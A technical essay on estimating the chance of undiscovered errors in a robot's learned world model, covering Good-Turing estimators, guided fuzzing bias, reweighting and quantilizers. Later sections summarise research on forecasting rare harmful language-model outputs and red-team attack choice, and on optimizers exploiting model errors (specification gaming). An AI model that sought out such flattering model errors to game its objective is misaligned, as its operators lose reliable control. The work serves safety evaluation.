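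The mean local estimator keeps a separate record for each seed. It estimates how likely a test made from that seed is to show something new, and averages these estimates according to how often the fuzzer uses each seed:

mean local estimate = the sum over all seeds of q × u.

Here q is the probability that the fuzzer picks the seed next, and u is the estimate for that seed. If the fuzzer has used the seed k times, u is:

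- the number of singletons in the seed's own record, divided by k;
- 1/(k + 2) if that record has no singletons, which is Laplace's rule for estimating the probability of something that has not happened in k attempts;
- 1 if k is zero.

Suppose a falsifier for the warehouse alters saved plans the way a fuzzer alters seeds. It has three saved plans, and it saved plan C only recently. Each singleton belongs to a class that appears nowhere else.

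| Saved plan | Chance of use (q) | Rollouts so far | Singletons | Local estimate (u) | q × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6,000 | 3 | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| B | 30% | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| C | 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% | 1% |

The mean local estimate is about 1.1%, nine times the 0.12% that Good-Turing gives for the same 9,020 rollouts. It is higher because plan C reaches unfamiliar territory and the falsifier will now use that plan in one rollout out of ten. But nearly all of the 1.1% comes from two singletons in 20 rollouts, a count compatible with a local chance of a new error anywhere from about 1% to 36%.

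An unused plan has an even larger effect. If the falsifier saved plan D and gave it a 10% chance of use, D would add 10 percentage points to the estimate before its first rollout. (In discussing their results, Lee and Böhme give an unused seed a value of 0.5, which would make it 5 points.) Keeping separate records for each plan can also inflate the estimate, because a class that appears once under plan C and hundreds of times under plan A counts as a singleton for C.

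### How far off the corrected estimates were

Lee and Böhme tested both corrections in guided campaigns on the eight programs they had used for unguided fuzzing, with 20 runs each. They also tried a version of the mean local estimator that, like their own estimator, counts tests containing a singleton instead of counting singletons. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so −2 means the estimate was 100 times too low and 1 means it was ten times too high.

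| Program | Average chance that a test covers new code | Reset | Mean local | Mean local, counting tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 9.6% | −2.26 | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| Freetype2 | 3.1% | −2.49 | 1.48 | 0.98 |
| Libxml2 | 1.9% | −2.01 | 1.88 | 1.18 |
| Libjpeg | 1.2% | −3.87 | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| Zlib | 0.36% | −3.93 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Libpcap | 2.0% | −5.29 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Jsoncpp | 0.11% | −3.09 | 2.87 | 2.83 |
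| Libpng | 0.66% | −4.46 | 1.65 | 1.62 |

With α set to 1, which is within the range that Böhme and colleagues recommend, the reset estimator was too low on every program, by a factor of about 100 on Libxml2 and nearly 200,000 on Libpcap. If the formula was computed as printed, much of this error could arise because the numerator covers a window that restarts with every new seed, while the denominator keeps growing.

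The mean local estimator was too high on every program, by a factor of 13 to about 740. Counting tests made a large difference on Sqlite3 and Freetype2, whose tests execute long stretches of code, and almost none on Zlib and Jsoncpp. Lee and Böhme think frequent new seeds are one reason, since each contributes a high estimate until the fuzzer has used it. In that case the number of singletons hardly matters.

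Ordinary relative error hardly penalizes an estimate that is 100,000 times too low, because even an estimate of zero has a relative error of exactly 1, however large the truth. By this measure, the reset estimator scores best of the three on all eight programs, with an average of about 0.9, compared with 17 to more than 7,000 for the original mean local estimator. But underestimates are the more dangerous error for someone deciding when to stop testing, because they can end a campaign too early. Using the mean local estimate would rarely do that, though it would waste time, often a great deal of it.

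The warehouse engineers could use the mean local formula if their falsifier altered plans from a saved list and they knew how often it picked each one. Bayesian optimization and gradient search have no such list. They change the distribution they draw tests from after every test, so each distribution produces only one test and nothing can recur within it.

### Waiting until guidance matters less

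Another approach is to run a guided search until guidance no longer helps it. Liyanage reports a proof that adaptive bias shrinks as a fuzzer generates more inputs, under assumptions he describes as realistic. It is hard to know when the bias has become small enough. One proposed signal is the point where f1 equals f2, and Attanayake and colleagues designed their plan to test it.

They measure the bias by running a guided and an unguided fuzzer from the same seeds. If S_G(n) and S_B(n) are the numbers of classes that the guided and unguided fuzzers have found after n inputs, the bias is

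Γ(n) = [S_G(n + 1) − S_G(n)] − [S_B(n + 1) − S_B(n)].

Γ is the average difference, over repeated runs, between the number of new classes the guided fuzzer finds with its next input and the number the unguided fuzzer finds. A guided fuzzer that runs out of discoveries early will later find new classes more slowly than an unguided one that is still catching up. Γ can therefore fall to zero and become negative while the two fuzzers still sample very differently.

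The experiment would use AFL++ with its guidance on and off, in 30 one-week runs for each program, extended to at most two weeks if f1 has not met f2. If waiting removes the bias, the guided and unguided estimates of the total reachable code should overlap once f1 meets f2. The two estimates could agree and still be wrong, so Attanayake and colleagues also plan to generate ten programs whose reachable code they know in advance. They presented this plan at a fuzzing workshop in February 2026, before they had results, and say the bias might shrink, level off or grow again during a campaign.

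The signal is unsafe for falsifiers that retest their discoveries, whatever they find. The warehouse falsifier that ran five variations of each failing plan would have f1 = f2 = 0 almost always, from its first few discoveries onward.

### Shuffling the log and extrapolating

A tester who can't remove the trend from a guided search can try to predict it. Liyanage found that the discovery probability in guided fuzzing falls roughly as a power of the number of inputs, so it follows a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Lines fitted to the first 10,000 of a billion inputs explained more than 97% of the variance for most of the programs tested.

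Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, turned this into a procedure for predicting the coverage rate per unit of testing:

- Take a stretch of the log that ends at unit i and starts at unit i^(1−α). With α = 0.3, the stretch that ends at unit 10,000 starts at about unit 631.
- Shuffle the units in the stretch. The count for each class stays the same, but the order no longer reflects what the fuzzer learned.
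- Go through the shuffled stretch and estimate the coverage rate after each unit from f1 and f2.
- Repeat this for stretches ending at every point in the campaign, fit a straight line to the logarithms of the estimates and of time, and extend the line into the future.

They compared the procedure's predictions with those of a standard ecological formula that assumes a fixed distribution, using 30 week-long campaigns on each of five programs. The procedure's error was at least ten times smaller on four of the programs. It did especially well on long predictions, up to three times the length of the campaign so far. They also predicted how long the fuzzer would take to reach a target rate. Here the procedure was clearly better on three programs, coming 35% to 77% closer to the target.

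Shuffling replaces the changing distribution with its average over the stretch. The next test comes from the newest distribution, so an estimate from one stretch is out of date, and the fitted line has to correct for that. This correction works when discoveries are frequent and decline steadily, as they do in a large program with thousands of branches. The warehouse log has only 40 discoveries, most of them early, and a single breakthrough into a new kind of situation would invalidate the fitted line.

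### When the search never reaches one kind of failure

All these corrections depend on the search leaving some evidence of what it missed. Structural engineers have a similar problem when they estimate the probability that a structure fails under random loads. An exact calculation for one load case takes a lot of computation, so they fit a faster statistical model, a Gaussian process, to a few exact results. The Gaussian process sorts a large random sample of load cases into safe and failing, and the engineers choose the next case to calculate exactly from those it classifies with the least certainty. They stop when the estimated error of its classifications is small enough.

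In *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, Yeh (2026) compared ways of choosing the next calculation on eleven problems. Some of the problems had several failure modes, which are separate regions of load cases where the structure fails. A run stopped when its estimated relative error was at most 2% in two consecutive rounds, or when its budget ran out. Yeh counted a mode as learned if its estimated probability was between half and twice the true one.

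On three systems with several modes, a gradient-based search from many starting points left a mode unlearned in 59 of 60 runs. Across the study, 198 runs ended with an unlearned mode, and all of them underestimated the probability of failure. Of these, 181 ran out of budget before they met the stopping rule, so an engineer would have known that the search was unfinished. The other 17 met the stopping rule, although their estimates were only 0.38 to 0.89 of the true probability. Yeh had not planned this analysis before seeing the data, so the exact proportions deserve some caution.

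The rule can fail because the error estimate comes from the same model that it is meant to check. The estimate adds up the model's probability that each case in the random sample is on the wrong side of the boundary, so a case that the model confidently but wrongly classifies as safe adds almost nothing. The model can make this mistake on every case in a failure mode that the search never reached, just as an error class that a fuzzer can't reach leaves no singletons.

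When choosing one point at a time, the methods that picked each calculation from the random sample itself were never significantly less accurate than the continuous searches, and Yeh recommends them as the default. But they produced 13 of the 17 runs that stopped too early with a low estimate. The paper therefore recommends checking which regions the calculations have covered, whatever the method.

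### What repairs do to the counts

Lee and Böhme avoid the question of repair by assuming that no bug has turned up yet, since a campaign normally ends when one does. World-model engineers expect to find errors and want to repair them and continue.

Suppose the world model is hand-built and each repair removes exactly one error class without side effects. Repairing all 40 known classes then leaves the 12 hidden ones unchanged. The failure rate under the random sampler drops from 3% to the total probability of the hidden classes, so the Good-Turing estimate of 0.12% is also a prediction of the failure rate after the repairs.

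The way the engineers keep the log can easily spoil this estimate:

- If they delete repaired classes from the log, f1 falls from 12 to zero and the estimate with it, although the hidden errors are all still there.
- If they repair each class as soon as it appears and continue testing the repaired model, no class can appear twice. All 40 become singletons, and the estimate rises to 0.4%.

A simple solution is to keep the original model and score both it and the repaired version on every new rollout. The reference simulator uses most of the compute, and its result can be reused for any number of world models. The original model would still fail on the repaired classes, so f1 and f2 would be counted as if nothing had been repaired. Engineers can keep a separate log for the repaired version to check whether the repairs worked.

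Retraining a learned world model is harder to account for because it can also create new errors and move the boundaries between classes. The old log then describes only the previous version, so n for the new version starts at zero.

The engineers can score the new version on the 10,000 stored reference rollouts with little effort. This shows which old failures have disappeared and whether any old successes now fail. But if they used those rollouts as training data, the new version will probably do better on them than on fresh ones, and a Good-Turing estimate from them will be too low. They should keep some rollouts out of the training data, or run new ones.

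Even a very good result on a small fresh sample supports only a weak claim. If the retrained model passes 1,000 fresh random rollouts without a failure, the Poisson limit of 3.7/n puts the chance of a new error below about 0.37%, which is three times the estimate for the old version. The engineers would need about 3,100 rollouts without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.12%. If they retrain every week, they can't run that many each time, so it makes sense to use small samples during development and save most of the random testing for the version they intend to use.

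### Keeping part of the search random

The simplest design runs two searches side by side. A guided falsifier uses whatever method finds errors best, and a random sampler with a fixed distribution provides the data for the estimate. This is somewhat less efficient, because most of the random rollouts will find no errors.

The engineers can use both logs without invalidating the estimate. Suppose 5,000 random rollouts show eight error classes exactly once each, and the guided falsifier has also found five of them. Each of the other three would still be undiscovered without its single random sighting. The chance that the next random rollout shows an error that neither search has found is therefore about 3/5,000, or 0.06%.

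This requires the guided falsifier to ignore the random log. If it starts from the random sampler's failures, it will find those classes of failure because the sampler found them, and the engineers will cross off singletons that the guided search would have missed on its own. They could avoid this by running a separate random sample for the guided search to learn from.

A second design separates learning from measuring. The engineers let the cross-entropy method adapt for, say, 2,000 rollouts, then freeze its distribution and draw 3,000 independent rollouts from it. They count the classes that appear once in the frozen phase and never in the adaptive one, and divide by 3,000. This gives a valid Good-Turing estimate for the frozen distribution, which is usually much more likely to produce severe errors than the original one. Drawing a tenth of the rollouts from the original distribution would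 keep some coverage of regions that the method stopped sampling early.

The engineers should choose the length of the frozen phase in advance. If they ended it whenever a new error appeared, as the windows of the reset estimator do, the timing of the discoveries would affect the estimate. The estimate applies only to searchers like the frozen one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) similarly limits the Good-Turing estimate in security testing to the risk from an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer of similar or lower efficiency.

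Engineers can also keep several fixed samplers and let the results decide how often to use each one. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier designed their power-grid method for this. For each sampler they compute an optimistic estimate of its discovery probability,

f1(i)/n(i) + C × √(ln(4t)/n(i)),

and they run the sampler with the highest value. Here n(i) is the number of tests from sampler i, t is the number of tests from all of them, and C is a constant. f1(i) counts the classes whose only sighting in any log came from sampler i, because an error that another sampler has also found is no longer hidden. The second term favours samplers with few tests, whose estimates are the least certain.

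With 10,000 tests, that second term is several percentage points wide, so for errors as rare as the warehouse's, the rule would pick the least-used sampler. The engineers could instead use the upper end of the Poisson interval, which gives up the theoretical guarantee but makes the choice depend on the counts. Suppose they have three samplers, one general, one that draws only heavy loads and one that draws only narrow aisles.

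| Sampler | Rollouts | Singletons | Good-Turing estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 10,000 | 12 | 0.12% | 0.21% |
| Heavy loads | 2,000 | 9 | 0.45% | 0.85% |
| Narrow aisles | 500 | 1 | 0.20% | 1.1% |

The next rollouts go to the narrow aisles because 500 rollouts there have not ruled out a high rate of new errors, even though the heavy loads have the higher estimate. If another 500 rollouts in the narrow aisles leave the singleton count at one, the upper limit on that rate falls to about 0.56%, and the rollouts after that go to the heavy loads.

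Each sampler's distribution stays fixed, so this avoids the main problem with guided search. A smaller bias remains, because the rule tends to abandon a sampler after a run of bad luck, when its estimate is too low. Before reporting an estimate for any one sampler, the engineers should draw a fixed number of further rollouts from it and compute f1/n from those alone.

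## What the estimate implies for a stronger searcher

The engineers estimated a 0.12% chance that the next random rollout shows a new error. In service, however, the robot's planner will choose the plans, and it is a stronger searcher than the sampler that produced the log because it looks for the best predicted outcome. Whether the 0.12% can be used to estimate the planner's risk depends on how the planner's choices relate to the sampler's.

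### Two probabilities for the same hidden errors

As before, error class i has probability p_i under the sampler and q_i under the planner. The p_i of the classes missing from the log add up to the discovery probability, m, and their q_i add up to the planner's risk, r.

On average, f1/n equals the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1) over all classes. This sum doesn't depend on any q_i, and neither do the averages of f2 and the other counts, because the planner had no part in producing the log. The log could have the same 40 classes and 12 singletons whether the planner never meets a hidden error or meets one every day. The engineers can estimate m from the counts, but to learn anything about r they also need a fact that relates the q_i to the p_i.

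Reliability engineers state this condition explicitly. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) discusses the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. Under the safety standard IEC 61508, engineers can claim a failure rate from tests, but the first assumption it lists is that the test inputs have the same distribution as the demands the system will face in operation. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) describes the dependence on one such distribution as one of the main problems with reliability testing.

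The number of errors in the world model doesn't depend on who searches for them, so if the model has at least a dozen hidden classes of error, as the Chao1 estimate suggests, they are also there when the planner searches. But this lower bound on the number of error classes puts no upper limit on how often the planner will encounter an error.

### Sampling from the people who will use the system

The simplest way to relate the two distributions is to make them equal. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) does this for ordinary software by treating each beta tester's report as a draw from the population of users. It uses the same formula as Böhme, but because the samples come from real users, the formula estimates the share of users who will encounter a new bug.

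Their upper bound holds only on average. In one simulation, 20 bugs each affect 5% of encounters. After 50 encounters, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true value 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of samples. A developer who needs a limit for a particular release still has to add a margin for chance.

The method needs automatic records of every encounter with a bug, but public bug archives usually hold one entry per bug, however many people encountered it. The method was therefore tested only on simulated populations.

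Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also argue that the bound covers bugs hidden behind other bugs. If an app crashes at sign-in, nobody can reach a second bug behind that screen without getting past the first, so the second cannot add to the number of affected users. This argument holds only until the first bug is repaired. Suppose 300 of 1,000 testers hit the sign-in crash and no bug turns up exactly once. The estimate is zero, but once the developers repair the crash, those 30% of users will reach whatever is behind it. The warehouse engineers have the same problem if they assign each rollout to its earliest error. Repairing a common error may expose a later one in the same rollouts, and the 0.12% does not include the later error.

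In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) also assume that the data come from the distribution the system will face. They extend the discovery probability to situations that are rare in the data as well as absent from it. Their blind-spot mass is the total probability of all states that appear fewer than τ times in the data, so τ = 1 gives the ordinary discovery probability. The leave-one-out argument gives an estimate for any τ. In the warehouse log, 58 rollouts belong to error classes seen one to five times, so the next rollout has about a 0.58% chance of showing a class seen fewer than five times so far.

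Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5 for both wearable motion sensor data and 275 hospital admissions. They take the agreement as a sign that deployed machine learning generally has such blind spots. The agreement is weak evidence for this, because the result depends heavily on how finely they divide the states. They classified each admission by a four-digit diagnosis code, and with only 275 admissions, few codes can appear five times.

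They also computed these figures from observed frequencies, which give every unseen state a probability of zero, so at τ = 1 the calculation would always return zero. Their motion data don't look like a sample of ordinary use either. Of the 1,674 five-second windows in their own dataset, 244 (about one in seven) are falls, which is far more often than anyone wearing such a device would fall.

### A planner that picks the best of N proposals

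Many planners generate proposals at random and let the world model rank them. Suppose the warehouse planner draws N proposals from the sampler's own distribution and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. It can pick a plan with an undiscovered error only if at least one of the N proposals has such an error. The chance that a single proposal is free of them is 1 − m, so the chance that all N are is (1 − m)^N, and the planner's risk is at most

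1 − (1 − m)^N.

The table gives this bound for the estimate of m and for three of its upper confidence limits.

| Discovery probability | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (the estimate) | 1.2% | 11% | 70% |
| 0.22% (normal approximation) | 2.2% | 20% | 89% |
| 0.67% (Ben-Hamou and colleagues) | 6.5% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 5.2% (Bubeck and colleagues) | 41% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

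A rate that seems negligible for one random rollout allows a 70% risk when the planner chooses among 1,000 proposals. With the most cautious limit, the engineers have no useful guarantee even at 100 proposals.

How close the planner comes to the bound depends on how the hidden errors affect the predicted score. If the world model wrongly predicts that the robot can cut a corner, the plan looks faster than any correctly predicted plan, and the planner picks it whenever it is among the proposals, so errors of this kind bring the risk up to the bound. If the errors are unrelated to the score, the chosen plan is no more likely to contain one than a random plan, and the risk stays at 0.12% however large N is. Errors that make a good plan look bad, such as a predicted collision that would not happen, lower the risk below 0.12% because the planner avoids those plans, but they make the robot somewhat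 less efficient.

The log contains both the predicted and the actual outcome of every rollout, so the engineers can estimate the rate of flattering errors separately. Suppose that in four of the twelve singletons the world model's prediction was better than the reference simulator's outcome. Good-Turing works for any subset of classes that the engineers define in advance, so the chance of a new flattering error is about 4/10,000, or 0.04%. For the best of 1,000 proposals, the bound then falls from 70% to 33%, plus the small contribution of the other errors. The 33% is rough because it is based on only four singletons.

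The proposals also share one situation, whereas the sampler drew a new one for every rollout. The bound still holds if the robot meets each situation as often as the sampler generated it, because 1 − (1 − x)^N is concave in x, and averaging over easy and hard situations can only lower the result. The reduction can be large. If all the hidden errors belong to 1% of situations, and 12% of the plans in those situations contain one, m is still 0.12%, but the planner can go wrong in only 1% of situations, whether it compares 100 proposals or 1,000. In those situations, however, flattering errors will mislead it almost every time.

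The bound does not cover a planner that refines its proposals. If the cross-entropy method draws 200 plans, adapts, and then draws 800 more, only the first 200 come from the sampler's distribution, so entering N = 1,000 in the formula would be wrong.

### Forecasting the worst of many draws

Good-Turing uses only whether and how a rollout failed. The size of each prediction error contains more information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a similar measure in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict the worst result among many thousands of queries from a test of a few hundred. Their measure is the chance that a given query produces some unwanted behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. For many queries this chance is small but not zero, so queries can be compared even when every answer in the test was harmless.

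The method takes the ten test queries with the highest chances and transforms each chance p into a score, −log(−log p). A result from the statistics of extremes suggests that, for high enough scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. The method fits a line to the ten points and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

With 900 test queries, 86% of the forecasts for the worst of 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the misuse settings, which used between 100 and 1,000 test queries, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method forecast too low a value 34% of the time, compared with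 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Most of these errors were tiny in absolute terms because the chances were tiny.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide which of two models should generate attacks, a cheap one that could make many attempts or an expensive one that could make few. This compares two best-of-N searches. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, against 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

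The warehouse engineers could try the same with the error in centimetres. If one rollout in 100 is off by more than 10 centimetres and one in 1,000 by more than 25, a straight line predicts that one in 10,000 is off by more than 40 and one in 100,000 by more than 55. They could then estimate how bad the worst of 100,000 sampled plans is likely to be, provided that the rarest errors follow the same pattern as the common ones. The model's error in letting the robot clip a corner is unrelated to how braking errors grow, so it might be 2 metres and fall far from the line.

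All of this still concerns larger numbers of draws from one distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and say they do not study what happens when it changes. They note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

### Limiting how far the planner can favour a plan

Suppose the engineers know that the planner is never more than k times as likely as the sampler to produce any given combination of situation and plan. Then q_i is at most k × p_i for every error class, and adding up over the hidden classes gives

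r ≤ k × m.

Picking the best of N is one example, with k = N. The planner can choose a plan only if one of the N draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance in a single draw. For N = 100, this upper bound is 12%, while the exact formula gives 11%.

A planner can keep k small by choosing less greedily. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a "quantilizer", an agent that ranks the actions from a trusted distribution by expected value and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%. Taylor proved that its expected cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, or 100 times if it picks from the top 1%. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, objects that it is unclear how to estimate the trusted distribution's expected cost. If the trusted distribution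 is the falsifier's sampler, the discovery probability answers part of that objection, since it measures how often the sampler runs into undiscovered errors.

Suppose the warehouse planner draws 1,000 proposals and picks in one of the following ways.

| How the planner picks | k | Risk at most, if m = 0.12% | Risk at most, if m = 0.22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| at random from all 1,000 | 1 | 0.12% | 0.22% |
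| at random from the best 100 | 10 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| at random from the best 10 | 100 | 12% | 22% |
| the best one | 1,000 | 70% | 89% |

The last row uses the exact formula. Choosing from the best 100 instead of taking the single best reduces the limit from 70% to 1.2%, but the robot will usually drive a somewhat slower route.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that other researchers independently arrived at the same method for planning with a learned world model. He also proves that there is no guarantee for any action outside the trusted distribution. He concludes that when actions vary continuously, each exact action has a probability of zero, so a planner that optimizes to one particular plan has no finite k. In his experiments, on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, quantilizers avoided the specification gaming that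 pure optimizers showed, but did somewhat worse than plain imitation of human players on two of the three. His agents approximated the human players' behaviour with neural networks, and he points out that the guarantee applies to the ideal quantilizer but not necessarily to the approximation.

Repeated choices are a further difficulty. MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor k can multiply with each choice. If a robot picks from the top 10% every few seconds, k is 10 for each choice but can reach 10^6 over six choices. Each choice also affects the robot's next situation, so the bound for a single choice is little help with errors that the robot reaches only through a series of individually attractive moves.

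Engineers might instead estimate k from how often different kinds of situation occur. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests, no failures and five classes of demand. If the tests match real use, the failure probability is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. But one class had only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If that class might make up 10.2% of real demands, the limit rises by the ratio of the two shares, a factor of 51, to about 5%, or 4% by an exact calculation. They then allow every class an uncertainty of ten percentage points. Adding 300 tests to the rare class reduces the worst-case limit to 0.22%, and adding 300 to each of the five classes restores the original 0.1%.

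The remedy is easy, so the warehouse engineers should make sure that no load or aisle is rare in their tests. But the method assumes that the tests within each class resemble real use, and a planner violates that assumption. It may visit a narrow aisle exactly as often as the sampler did, for a ratio of 1, yet choose a plan there that clips the corner, which the sampler tried once in a million rollouts. Dividing a class more finely can never lower the largest ratio, because the ratio for a whole class is an average of the ratios for its parts. Any k that engineers compute from broad classes is therefore a lower limit on the true k.

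Bishop's earlier method has a similar basis. He rescales the worst-case reliability bound by how much more often each segment of a program's code will run in the new use, and in some cases derives a limit that holds for any change in use. A program has a finite list of segments, but a neural network performs much the same calculations for every input, so we can't learn which errors remain by running more of its code.

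### Reweighting the old rollouts

If the engineers can run the planner in simulated situations and record its plans, they can try to correct the estimate instead of bounding it. The problem is one of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input does not. *JAWS* (2022) describes this as a strong but common assumption. It holds here by construction, because the world model's prediction for a plan is equally wrong whoever proposed the plan. According to *JAWS*, the most common correction weights each observation by the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old.

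When tests are sorted into classes, reweighting their results is simple arithmetic. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) compares how often each class of conditions appears among existing tests with how often it should appear in use, and reweights the results accordingly.

The same idea works for undiscovered errors. Take out one rollout at a time, as in the derivation of Good-Turing. If the rollout is a singleton, count its weight w instead of 1, where w is the planner's probability for that input divided by the sampler's. The estimate of the planner's risk is then

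(sum of w over the singletons) / n.

On average, this equals the planner's risk after n − 1 tests, as long as the sampler can generate everything the planner can. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) requires the same condition, which it calls dominance, and notes that without further assumptions, data from the old population cannot determine the error rate in the new one.

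Suppose eleven of the twelve singletons involve plans that the planner is half as likely to choose as the sampler, and the twelfth involves a plan that it is 200 times as likely to choose. The weights add up to 205.5, so the planner's estimated risk is about 2.1%. Without the twelfth singleton it would be 0.055%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one rollout that the sampler might easily have missed.

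A more extreme example shows that an estimate can be right on average but far off in any one log. Suppose the planner always clips the corner and the sampler does so once in a million rollouts. The true risk is 100%, and each sampled clip has a weight of a million. About 99% of logs with 10,000 rollouts contain no clip, so the corner adds nothing to the estimate. In the other 1%, it appears once and the estimate is 1,000,000/10,000, or 10,000%. The average over all logs is about 100%, as it should be, but no single log gives an estimate close to that.

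The weights are also hard to obtain. One common technique is to train a classifier on equal numbers of plans from the two sources to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a plan a 1% chance of having come from the sampler, the plan's weight is 99. But 10,000 plans from each source are too few to distinguish a weight of 10,000 from one of a million.

Chung, Haas and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization*, tried to train models for a new distribution without using data from it. Training data often come from several overlapping sources, and items that appear in only one source suggest, as singletons do, that others are missing. Chung and colleagues divided the data by the value of one feature, used a relative of Chao1 to estimate how many items were missing from each part, and then either gave more weight to the examples in the sparse parts or generated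 artificial ones there.

Weighting cannot supply examples that the training data lack. In one experiment, the training pictures showed black dogs and non-black cats, while the test pictures had animals of all colours. Weighting improved accuracy only slightly, even for methods that had access to the test pictures, because there were almost no black cats to give more weight to. Artificial examples helped more. In another test, which predicted cars' fuel consumption from data that came mostly from one of three cities, weighting did worst and one type of artificial example did best. Chung and colleagues warn that this type can mislead the model if the two distributions are far apart.

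Their method also assumes that the regions with the most missing items are those the sample underrepresents. This may be false for a planner. Singletons in the heavy-load rollouts suggest that the sampler has more to find there, but the planner may rarely choose such plans and instead spend its time in an aisle where the log looks complete.

### Errors the sampler almost never generates

When the planner chooses plans that the sampler practically never produces, no analysis of the log can help, including one that uses k or the weights, and the proof is short.

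Suppose two world models, A and B, are identical except that B has additional errors to which the sampler gives a total probability of 10^−6. These might be a single error, or the thousand one-in-a-billion errors that Chao1 cannot detect. Suppose also that B's planner runs into one of them every time because B's predictions there are too favorable.

If both models are tested on the same 10,000 random rollouts, the logs differ only if at least one rollout hits an additional error. The chance that none does is (1 − 10^−6)^10,000, or about 99%. When none does, the logs are identical, including the inputs, the size of every prediction error, f1 and f2. Any method of analysis therefore gives the same answer for both models at least 99% of the time.

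Suppose a method reports an upper limit below 100% for the planner's risk in 95% of A's logs. It must do the same in at least 94% of B's logs, although the planner's risk in B is 100%. A method valid for every possible planner would therefore have to report a limit of 100% nearly every time, which is useless. Mossel and Ohannessian's impossibility result concerned the relative accuracy of an estimate for the sampler itself. Here the log can give an excellent estimate for the sampler and still be consistent with any risk from 0 to 100% for the planner.

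With random testing, about three million rollouts would give a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the additional errors. At a minute each, that is nearly six years of computing, and the same argument would still apply to errors with a total probability of 10^−9.

These errors are dangerous only to a searcher whose plans follow a different distribution from the sampler's. A planner that takes the best of 1,000 of the sampler's own proposals would meet them in at most 0.1% of its choices. But even a simple planner can leave that distribution. If a plan consists of ten commands with five possible values each, there are 5^10, or nearly ten million, possible plans, and a random sampler produces any particular one about once in ten million tries. A planner that chooses one command at a time, keeping the best value at each step, can reach that plan after comparing only 50 options.

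*Embedded Agency* argues that when a system's optimization works against its designers, the problem does not appear until the optimization is powerful enough. A falsifier that searches less hard than the planner may therefore find no trace of this kind of failure.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers the same gap for AI systems in general. It treats a red team, a group that searches for inputs on which a system behaves catastrophically, as a random input generator, and tries to estimate the chance that it would ever succeed. Because users may search with more resources than the red team had, one suggestion is to add noise to the inputs until their distribution includes every possible failure. However, most failures in such a wide distribution would be unrealistic, and the realistic ones could be extremely rare.

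The Center's more ambitious proposal is to estimate the chance of failure from the network's internal structure, without having to find a failing input. For example, if a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was independently active one time in 100, the chance would be 10^−40. When the Center described this work, its methods had not yet done better than importance sampling, a standard technique that also relies on the network's weights. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the chosen distribution of inputs. If a system fails only on inputs the red team cannot construct, those inputs are outside the red team's distribution, and the estimate would not cover them.

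### The case for transfer and the case against

The estimate applies best to a planner that draws its proposals from the sampler, meets the same situations and picks at random from a sizeable fraction of the proposals. Its risk is then at most a known multiple of 0.12%. Such a planner gives up some performance, but engineers can build it.

For other planners, the risk might still be modest. Random plans include many that no sensible planner would choose, such as braking hard while turning at full speed, and some of the hidden errors probably appear only under plans like these. For a planner that prefers smooth driving, the q_i of these errors are close to zero. Jones and colleagues similarly note that searching for failures by optimization can turn up cases too rare to matter in practice. Severe errors may also cover enough neighbouring inputs for a random sampler to hit some of them, as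 the tests by Shi and colleagues in PushT suggest. However, those tests used a coarse grid and could not have detected an error narrower than the grid spacing.

However, the planner picks the plans with the best predictions, so it favors plans whose predictions are too good because of an error in the model. A random sampler has no such bias, and the errors that matter most to the planner can therefore be among the rarest in the log. It would be wrong to assume that the two tendencies cancel out.

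 In the absence of evidence about a particular planner, the engineers should treat the 0.12% as a statement about the sampler only.

They can get that evidence by including the planner's own plans in the tests. If a randomly chosen tenth of the rollouts use the planner's plans, the combined distribution gives every plan at least a tenth of the probability that the planner gives it. So k is at most 10, even for plans that the sampler would never produce. An estimate of 0.12% for the combined distribution then implies that the planner's risk is at most about 1.2%.

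The planner's share of the rollouts also gives a direct estimate of its risk of hitting a new error. If 1,000 rollouts come from the planner and none shows an error class that appears only once in the log, the Poisson limit of 3.7/n puts that risk below about 0.37% per plan. The corner that the planner clips every morning would be one of the most common errors in the log, but would almost certainly be missing if those 1,000 rollouts were left out.

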